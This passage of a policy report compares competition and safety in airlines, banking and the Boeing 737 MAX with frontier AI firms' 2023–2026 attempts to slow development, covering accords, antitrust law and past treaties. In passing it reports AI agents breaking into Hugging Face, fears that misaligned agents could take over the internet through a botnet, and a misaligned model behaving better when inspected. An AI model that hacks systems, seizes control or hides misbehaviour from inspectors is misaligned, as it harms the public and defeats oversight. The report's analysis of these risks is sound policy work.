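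An airline whose profit margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference, had about 7% fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. Good managers might produce both profits and safety, so Rose compared each airline with its own average, and the link between profits and safety became stronger. It was clearest among the smaller airlines and absent among the largest. Rose suggests that the largest may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, may watch them more closely.

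Airlines can lose money for reasons other than competition, so accident records from before and after deregulation are more direct evidence of its effect on safety. Rose's data show no rise in accidents after 1978, when competition increased. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, fatal accidents averaged 3.8 a year after deregulation, compared with 6.3 before it. That doesn't show that competition made flying safer either, because Rose estimates that the accident rate was falling by about 7% a year over the whole period. That trend alone would cut the rate by 40% in seven years.

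Later research complicates the link between profit and safety. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. Madsen's explanation is that managers near a target are the most tempted to save on safety to reach it. If so, an AI company would be most likely to cut corners when a little more speed would win it the lead or a revenue target, and less likely when it was hopelessly behind. This contradicts the usual view that companies far behind take the most risks, as well as Rose's results for small airlines.

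### Banks with less to lose

American deposit insurance long charged every bank the same rate, however risky its loans. Owners kept the profits when risky loans succeeded, while the insurance fund repaid depositors if the bank failed. Yet serious trouble began only in the early 1980s, about fifty years after the system started. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether competition explains the delay.

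The explanation depends on a bank's charter value, which is what its licence to operate is worth because of the profits the bank can expect. Owners lose this value if the bank fails. Suppose a bet earns a bank's owners $10 million half the time and ruins the bank the other half. If the charter is worth $20 million, the owners lose $5 million on average by betting. If competition has cut the charter's value to $5 million, they gain $2.5 million on average. Keeley (1988) had set out the same hypothesis in a working paper, using records of 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley linked the decline in charter values to riskier assets and thinner capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses.

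Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, found that from the mid-1980s a high charter value still restrained risk-taking, but less so in the later years they studied, even though charter values had risen a lot. By then banks held more capital, and a 1991 law required regulators to step in earlier when a bank's capital ran low and let them charge risky banks more for insurance. Regulation seems to have partly replaced high profits as a restraint on risk-taking.

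Other economists doubt that competition makes banks riskier. More competition can lower interest rates on loans, which makes borrowers less likely to default, and one study found that bad loans decreased after states removed barriers to competition. Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes that the question is hard to settle because a booming town attracts new banks and also produces more lending, so both rise even if neither causes the other.

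Two studies found ways around this problem. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) used the fact that American states let in banks from other states at different times between 1982 and 1995. A bank close to a newly admitted state faced more new competition than one further away, so Jiang and colleagues could compare banks within the same state and year. Moving a bank from low to high competition raised its share price volatility, and its expected loss on its worst trading days, by about 50%. Its profits and charter value also fell, as Keeley's account predicts.

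Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) studied national banks in the nineteenth century, when opening one in a town of more than 6,000 people took twice as much capital as in a smaller town. Towns just above and just below that line were otherwise much alike. Where the requirement was lower, banks lent more and the local economy grew more, but banks also took more risk and failed more often. I find this the most convincing of the banking studies, because the rule created the difference in competition and the study counts actual failures.

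The wider literature is less clear about whether competition makes banks less stable. Havránek and Žigraiová, in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the results depended systematically on how researchers defined competition and stability, so a reader could choose definitions that support either side.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The link between a rival's product and a fatal design is easiest to trace with the Boeing 737 MAX, because official investigators obtained Boeing's internal records. The main American account is the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020.

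In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul aircraft with engines that burned much less fuel. In July 2011 American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft along with 200 from Boeing. Within weeks Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing the entirely new aircraft it had been considering, which would have taken years longer. The House committee concluded that competition with the A320neo put the 737 programme under great financial pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule.

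The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled in steep climbs. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically if a sensor showed the nose too high. The investigations found problems at several stages:

- MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, so a single faulty part could set it off. Boeing made the software more powerful during development.
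- In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance let designers assume a response within four seconds.
- Boeing persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and not to require simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots turned out to need that training.
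- Managers cut thousands of planned hours from avionics testing, flight-test support and simulator work.

The manufacturer's position when it made the promise to Southwest resembles that of the New York garages. An airline saves money if its pilots can move to a new aircraft without simulator training, so the customer wanted less of a safety measure and the manufacturer had a strong reason to agree.

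On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor repeatedly set off MCAS, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the design and mistakes in maintenance. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people and bringing the total deaths to 346.

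China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the European Union and many other countries followed on 12 March. The FAA at first said it saw no reason to act, but grounded the aircraft on 13 March. It allowed flights again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and the FAA required simulator training.

Competition set Boeing's schedule and shaped its decision about training, but it does not fully explain the crashes. Airbus was competing too, and the A320neo had no comparable crashes in those years. The committee also blamed a culture of concealment at Boeing and weak oversight by the FAA, which let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who did this work reported undue pressure. A company with no rival could have had the same culture and regulator, but it would have had much less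 reason to refuse simulator training.

### How airlines came to share their mistakes

By then, Boeing, Airbus and competing airlines had worked together on safety for about two decades. In 1997 a White House commission asked the aviation industry and the FAA to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80% within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and the government formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Its analysts looked for recurring causes of past accidents and ranked possible fixes by how much risk each would remove. Members adopted the best ones, such as systems that warn pilots when they are flying towards the ground, mostly without waiting for new rules. From 2007 a related programme pooled flight-recorder data and pilots' reports from many airlines.

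According to the FAA, the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Some of that drop would have happened anyway. If accident rates had kept falling at the 7% a year that Rose measured for earlier decades, they would have halved in that time.

Several conditions made the sharing possible. The FAA promised not to punish airlines or pilots for most errors the data revealed, unless they were deliberate or criminal, and federal rules kept the data from the public. An independent nonprofit, MITRE, held the pooled records and removed names. Airlines had little to lose by helping one another, because they did not sell tickets by claiming to be safer than their competitors, and a crash at one airline can frighten passengers away from all of them. The FAA also took part alongside the airlines and could write a binding rule if the members did nothing.

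None of this caught the flaw in the 737 MAX. Pooled data help find problems that many crews have already met, but MCAS, the flawed flight-control software, was new, rarely activated, and unknown to the pilots who might have reported it.

### What carries over to AI companies

AI companies resemble the New York garages because, as Askell and colleagues argued, customers cannot easily judge the danger and much of the harm would fall on other people. Some customers may prefer a less careful product, such as a coding agent that asks permission less often.

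The garages resemble the outside testers of AI models even more closely. New York's garages failed as inspectors because customers chose their garage and could switch to another. Bennett and colleagues note that bond-rating agencies, which are paid by the companies they rate, gave higher ratings after a third agency entered the market. AI companies also choose which outside groups test a model before release. Anthropic did so with Mythos 5.1, though nothing suggests that it wanted a lenient verdict. If testers began competing for access or fees, adding more testers could weaken the tests.

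The banking studies apply less neatly to AI companies. A company worth more than a trillion dollars has a lot to lose, which on Keeley's reasoning should make it careful. But that value consists mostly of profits it expects to earn by staying near the front. If it starts to fall behind, the value shrinks, and its owners have less to lose from a risky release. The public would bear most of the harm from a disaster, much as the insurance fund bore the losses of failed banks. However, competition need not make every company behave alike. In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) shows that markets with many small companies can avoid misconduct if companies respond to new rivals by finding niches. Anthropic's appeal to large customers who want reliable models is such a niche, although the frontier has a few giants rather than many small companies.

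Most of the differences between these industries and AI make AI look worse. The industries in these studies already had regulators, and the results of Rose and of Furlong and Kwan both suggest that strong supervision weakens the link between financial pressure and risk. A regulator must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra before the UK institute had finished its tests. Liability is also a weaker deterrent against AI takeover. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge over the MAX. The threat of such penalties gives a manufacturer some reason to be careful, but it would give an AI company no additional reason to prevent a takeover.

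Aviation also learns from frequent, small failures. In Rose's data from the early 1980s, airlines reported about 87 dangerous incidents and 3 accidents per million departures, so they had many warnings for each accident. AI companies also have incidents to study, including the Hugging Face break-in. But a misaligned model, unlike a faulty sensor, might behave better when it is being inspected, which would hide the problem.

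The 737 MAX is a poor guide to the final stage of an AI takeover because the aircraft could not resist being grounded. Regulators grounded it only after a second crash, even though they had a certified design, crash investigators and an official estimate of the danger. They could still do so within three days of that crash, because every aircraft was either on the ground or about to land.

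## Attempts by AI companies to slow down together

Some AI companies have been discussing a joint slowdown, in which they would all build stronger models more slowly than they could. This would go further than the cooperation among airlines, which pooled their accident data but never agreed to fly less. The table lists the main calls for a slowdown and the main safety agreements of the same years.

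| Date | Attempt | Who took part | What it meant for the speed of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter | More than 30,000 people | Called for a pause of at least six months |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies | Each company would stop if it judged a risk intolerable |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's post on slowing down | Anthropic | Called for a way to slow or pause together |
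| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier petition | 1,386 employees of frontier companies by November | Asked the American government to help buy time |
| August 2026 | White House testing framework | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Testing up to 30 days before public release |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei's pacing plan | Anthropic, with public support from the heads of three rivals | Proposed limits, with none agreed |
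| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | No limit |

### The 2023 letter and the Seoul commitments

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the 2023 letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. They wanted the labs to spend the time writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit.

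No frontier company announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may have done part of what the signatories wanted, but for its own reasons. Elon Musk signed the letter, but he had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier in the month it was published.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company now called Z.AI, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

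In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. On paper this is the strongest promise that frontier companies have made together, and it covered a Chinese company as well as American ones. But each company chose its own threshold and judged for itself whether it had crossed that threshold, and nobody could penalise a company that broke the promise. The promise led many companies to publish safety frameworks, but several of these allowed the company to take careless competitors into account. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause.

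### The calls of summer 2026

On 4 June 2026, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's research arm, published a post arguing that companies and governments should create a way to slow or briefly pause frontier development together. According to Quartz, their main reason was that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors. Clark told CNN that the industry had no way to slow down.

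Anthropic did not offer to pause alone because it thought that would only change who led. It thought a credible slowdown required several well-funded companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. It expected checking to be hard because a company can hide a training run more easily than a government can hide a missile silo. A company that secretly kept going could take the lead.

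These conditions are sensible, since hidden progress also makes restraint break down in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the conditions are so demanding that a company could endorse them without expecting ever to have to pause. Anthropic's only firm promise was to hold discussions with policymakers, researchers and other companies and to publish the results.

The staff petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July with 1,132 names. It had 1,386 by November, according to *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026), a comparison of four open letters on AI. The signatories, who all worked at frontier companies, organised with help from two nonprofits. They blamed competition between companies and between countries for holding back safety work, and asked the American government to help "buy time to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight."

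More than a thousand employees signed the petition, so worry about competition extends well beyond the few people who have resigned over it. The signers are not a random sample of staff, however, and their views may not be those of most employees. They asked the government to act, although their own managers could have slowed down at any time, which makes sense only if they thought one company slowing down would not be enough.

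### Government testing before release

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a US government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models before release. OpenAI cites such partnerships as a building block for federal rules. President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026, and by early August the White House had agreed on a voluntary framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The framework provides for testing up to 30 days before public release. The companies obtained protection for their intellectual property and a say in which models it covers.

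Thirty days of testing could delay a launch if the company would otherwise have released the model immediately. It would not slow development much, because the company could keep using the model internally during the tests.

According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Dario Amodei called in a June essay for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and for a legal power to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Such a law would set a common rule, at least for American companies, whereas a company can leave the voluntary framework if a rival gets ahead.

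### Amodei's plan and the response

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress in AI abilities. Amodei had changed position because AI had begun to advance much faster since the summer, by helping to build its own successors, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

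The plan has three parts, and companies need not complete them in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks.
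- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warns that some of this is legally difficult without government support.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and work out how to verify them.

Anthropic committed itself at once to embedded evaluators, whatever its rivals did. The rest depended on other people.

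Amodei had thought the 2023 proposal made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two would be useful, because researchers can learn about these problems from current models. This argument is stronger than a general appeal for caution, since in Gan's model a slowdown helps only if safety knowledge grows during it.

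Rivals responded within hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Musk, who had already supported a slowdown by signing the 2023 letter, wrote, "Dario is right." Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote that the details needed work "but the direction is correct". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

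OpenAI gave more detail than the others. Days before Amodei's essay, it had said it would work with other frontier companies with or without government support, and would back international rules on when development should slow or stop. It also committed to embedded evaluators. Altman later said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would remain rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and proving that a model is safe have significant costs.

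As Altman describes it, pacing is mostly a side effect of doing more safety work. That could still matter a great deal, but it isn't a limit that every company has to observe. A company that found a more efficient way to monitor its models could speed up again and still say it was pacing. Berkowitz noted that it was not yet clear whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant.

The timing also gave them reasons to speak up. The American midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act, and Senator Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that supporting a slowdown might be the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules written by others.

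### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the companies build frontier models, and the sixth, Nvidia, sells chips to much of the industry. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of controls that companies training frontier models should have:

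1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

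The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the accord creates no new legal requirement and does not limit the speed of development or the size of training runs. Trump called it "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for a company that breaks it. Companies apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. New York's car inspections had a similar weakness, because drivers chose which garage inspected their car.

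On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face break-in, which illustrated how much depends on a company's own managers. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that company emails showed executives asking for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. The second and fourth layers of the accord are meant to catch such a failure. A board committee that heard about the warnings might have stopped the tests if its members had been willing to overrule the managers.

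Amodei and Zuckerberg, who both signed, said that more would follow, and Amodei called the document only "a start". David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that the job was done. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological change had made a House task force's earlier proposals obsolete.

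### October to December 2026

In November, Amodei proposed an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. The speed limits would go beyond the accord and the testing framework by applying to work inside a company. Amodei reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He also praised a White House plan for an emergency line that the United States and China can use to report AI incidents to each other.

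The evaluators' usefulness will depend on the terms they work under. In September, more than 200 academics, auditors and others signed a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI independently. According to Pielemeier, the signatories wanted the conditions for credible evaluation to become standard and enforceable. A company that can rewrite or end its evaluators' contract can still limit what they see.

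Governments and companies made two more joint statements. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), dated 10 November, the signatories commit to cooperate on the safe adoption of AI and state that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. In early December, companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the ten Dumfries House Principles on responsible development, which promise a "human-centred" approach. Negotiations began about two months earlier, after King Charles III invited the parties to a meeting in Scotland, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Both texts are too general to specify when a company should delay a model.

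### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Critics doubt the companies' motives. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Cory Doctorow, who writes about monopoly in the technology industry, and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, people would know their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the regulated companies.

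In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the danger is real but objects to the people who would manage it. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to sell its shares when it called for a slowdown. Sacks's remedy would leave the companies to restrain themselves, an arrangement Karpf distrusts.

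How much a rule protects the leading companies depends on its design. If mandatory audits cost every company $100 million a year, they would take about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate of $17 billion a quarter, but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $200 million a year. A rule that applied only to the strongest models would spare the start-up. A limit on the speed of frontier development would restrict the leaders most in the short run, but it could also preserve their positions if other companies were not allowed to catch up.

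In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, the leader waits while the company behind continues at full speed and catches up. Amodei wrote instead that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That phrase gives the critics some support, because a leader that accepted a smaller advantage would be easier to believe.

Amodei answers the general charge by saying that Anthropic has supported regulation for years despite accusations of hype and of seeking favourable rules. That shows consistency, but a company could also have wanted favourable rules for years. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators is better evidence of good faith, because it applied to Anthropic before anyone else had to follow. On the other side, Horowitz has a financial interest in light regulation. The risk that rules will protect incumbents is a reason to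 write them carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

### Why a joint delay may be unlawful

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing not to compete. A company can usually slow down on its own without breaking the law, as OpenAI did in August. Legal problems arise when one company delays a product because a rival has promised to do the same.

In the United States, a court would reason roughly as follows:

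1. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. The agreement need not be in writing.
2. A plain agreement between competitors to sell less is normally illegal in itself, whatever the reason for it. A judge could treat a pact to delay new models this way.
3. If the pact is part of a wider collaboration, such as a common safety standard, the court weighs its benefits for competition against the harm.
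4. The companies cannot defend it by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that only Congress could make an exception.

The argument that a race between AI companies is unsafe looks much like the engineers' argument. Companies that lost an antitrust case could be fined $100 million or more, their executives could go to prison, and customers could sue for three times their losses.

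Article 101 of the EU's main treaty on competition explicitly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. In 1969 the four largest American car makers settled a US government suit accusing them of jointly holding back pollution-control equipment.

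Both car cases concerned agreements that kept cars dirtier than they could have been. An agreement among AI companies would aim to make products safer, so a court might view it more favorably. EU law allows a restrictive agreement if it promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. A temporary, public agreement to complete certain tests might qualify. The companies would first have to judge for themselves whether it did, and would risk a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue if they were wrong.

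How risky joint action is therefore depends on what the companies agree to do. These are rough assessments of American law:

| Joint action | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Congress for a speed limit | Very low | The law protects joint appeals to government |
| Sharing reports of dangerous incidents | Low | Companies need not reveal prices or launch plans |
| Writing common safety tests | Low to moderate | Courts usually weigh the benefits, but a test designed to exclude small rivals would be a problem |
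| Promising not to release a model until it passes | Moderate | It can delay products, though each company may launch as soon as it passes |
| Agreeing on launch dates or a cap on computing power | High | It directly limits what companies can sell |

Trump's presence at the signing of the accord does not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that informal approval by officials did not protect oil companies that had combined to raise prices. The standards meetings that the accord calls for are probably legally safe if the companies discuss tests and incidents, but less so if they discuss when each will release its next model.

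Companies can reduce the antitrust risk of slowing down together in several ways. They can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge their plan, but customers and states could still sue. In December 2024, the department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors and referred companies to statutes and court decisions instead. A 1984 law gives registered research ventures and standards bodies more lenient antitrust treatment, but it does not protect agreements to restrict members' own research outside the venture.

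The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence, and it gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. But Congress wrote the act mainly to help industry produce more, so an agreement to hold products back would be a new use that opponents could challenge.

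Congress can also pass an antitrust exemption. In 1990 it gave television companies three years to agree on guidelines for reducing violence in their programmes. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the AI companies' call for an exemption as "a ruse". An exemption that covered only published safety standards, expired after a few years and required a government official at every meeting would reduce some of that suspicion. A law that set the limit directly would remove the need for an exemption, because obeying the same law is not an agreement between companies.

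Companies might also slow down without making an agreement, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Each company in the model watches the other and slows down because it expects the other to respond. American law does not punish companies merely for acting alike, but their conduct becomes harder to defend if they also exchange private promises. Embedded evaluators could help companies watch each other by publishing what they find, but an evaluator who passed one company's plans to another could become part of an unlawful agreement.

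### Whether any company has slowed because its rivals agreed to

There is no public record of AI companies trying to slow down together. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in August came closest, but neither company had promised the other anything. The September statements may have partly influenced Anthropic's November decision to delay its next model, though the company presented it as its own choice.

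Releases have not obviously slowed either. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, two to three months after GPT-6 Astra, which had come ten weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies plan models months in advance, so a policy change in September might not affect launch dates until 2027. It could affect the size and timing of training runs earlier, and the evaluators embedded at Anthropic can see those. If OpenAI's evaluators get the same access and both teams publish comparable reports, each company will be able to check whether the other is slowing down.

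## Whether a race between companies is easier to stop than a race between states

The main reason to expect a race between companies to be easier to stop than a race between states is that a government can make a company stop, but nobody can make the American or Chinese government stop. An evaluator working inside OpenAI could report that the company was still racing, but could not stop it. When the American government ordered Anthropic on the evening of 12 June 2026 to cut off foreign users of its two strongest models, the company withdrew them from everyone within hours. But the United States and China compete largely through their companies, so a government may not want to use this power, and it has no such power over companies abroad.

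### Six points of comparison

| | Companies in one country | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a stop | Their government, if a law allows it | Nobody; each can veto a UN Security Council resolution |
| How others detect cheating | Subpoenas, audits, staff who speak up | Satellites, spies and any inspections both accept |
| Number of competitors | About five at the American frontier, and more can enter | Two |
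| What a competitor loses by stopping | Customers, investors, the means to pay for computing power | Military and economic power |
| Legal barriers | Antitrust law for private agreements; lawsuits against a government order | Ratification, which for an American treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate |
| How fast a stop takes effect | Hours for an existing power, months or years for a new law | Usually years |

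The only clear reason a race between states would be easier to stop is that it has fewer competitors. Two governments can settle the matter between themselves, whereas a well-funded new company can reach the frontier quite fast. xAI, for example, was fourth in Artificial Analysis's ranking about three and a half years after it was registered.

Investigators can learn far more about a company than about a foreign state. After the 737 MAX crashes, a congressional committee obtained Boeing's internal records, whereas treaty inspectors see only what the host government allows. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but they cannot show whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

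A company loses less by stopping if its rivals stop too. If the US government halted work on new models at every American company, none would lose customers to another, and all could keep selling their existing models. A year of sales at Anthropic's third-quarter rate would nearly cover the computing bills due within twelve months, and the company has ample cash, so it could survive a year without a new model. Several years would be much harder, because it can afford its later computing commitments only if sales keep growing fast. A government would not go bankrupt by stopping, but if it fell behind a hostile rival, nobody could compensate it for the loss of security.

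*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes companies' worry that agreeing among themselves would bring antitrust trouble. A government order removes that worry.

### One scientific pause and three treaties

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until someone had assessed the danger. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety precautions matched to each experiment's risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the American research, made such precautions a condition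 of its grants.

The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments succeeded, but it was unusually easy to keep. It lasted seven months, few laboratories could do the work, and hardly anyone yet stood to profit from it. Compliance slipped once there was a prize to win. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing with a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid (a loop of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. Private companies did not have to follow the NIH rules. Like the insulin teams, frontier AI companies have close rivals and a large prize to win, but they do not depend on government grants.

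The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is more encouraging, because companies ended up asking for the limit. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that destroy the ozone layer, and had opposed restrictions on them for a decade. In 1986 it came out in favour of an international limit. Two things had changed its interests:

- American producers expected their own government to restrict them, as it had restricted aerosol sprays in 1978. A purely American rule would have left their European competitors free to sell.
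- DuPont was developing substitutes that cost more than CFCs. They would sell well only if everyone had to give up CFCs.

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making them, and in 1990 the member governments agreed on a complete phase-out. They banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. Eventually every member of the United Nations joined. Anyone with the right instruments could detect cheating by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Within about a year of the report, emissions were falling sharply.

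AI companies share DuPont's first motive, because an American company that expects regulation would rather it bind Chinese competitors too. The second motive is mostly missing, since no company has a safer product that customers would buy if stronger models disappeared. Also, no instrument in one country can detect a secret training run in another.

Nuclear powers faced the same detection problem in the 1950s. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. By then France, which had not agreed to stop, had tested its first bombs. Negotiators could not agree on a permanent ban because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year to check suspicious tremors and the Soviet side offered three at most. In July 1963 they avoided the dispute by agreeing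 to a ban that excluded underground tests.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed the next month, therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. The three signatories moved their testing underground and, apart from radioactive leaks from those tests, have largely kept to the treaty. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. A limit on public releases of AI models would leave a similar gap, because few outsiders can see what a company does with a model internally.

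The lack of inspections mattered most in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, expanded its weapons programme soon after signing. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In 1980 the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty but could not prove it. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

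The Soviet scientists who knew about the breach had to leave the country to report it safely. An employee of an American AI company can go to a regulator or a newspaper, and risks being sued or losing their career rather than being imprisoned for treason. Such a company would struggle to keep a secret for twenty years if thousands of its staff knew it, but it would not need to keep it that long if the dangerous period lasts only a year or two.

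### What governments can do now

In those cases, no government stopped a company against its will. Several governments now have some power to delay or block an AI model, and some have used it.

| Authority | Power | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Require a licence before foreigners get access | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| White House | Ask a company to submit a model for testing or limit its release | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June to July 2026 |
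| European Commission | Since August 2026, have a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with fines for refusing | None known |
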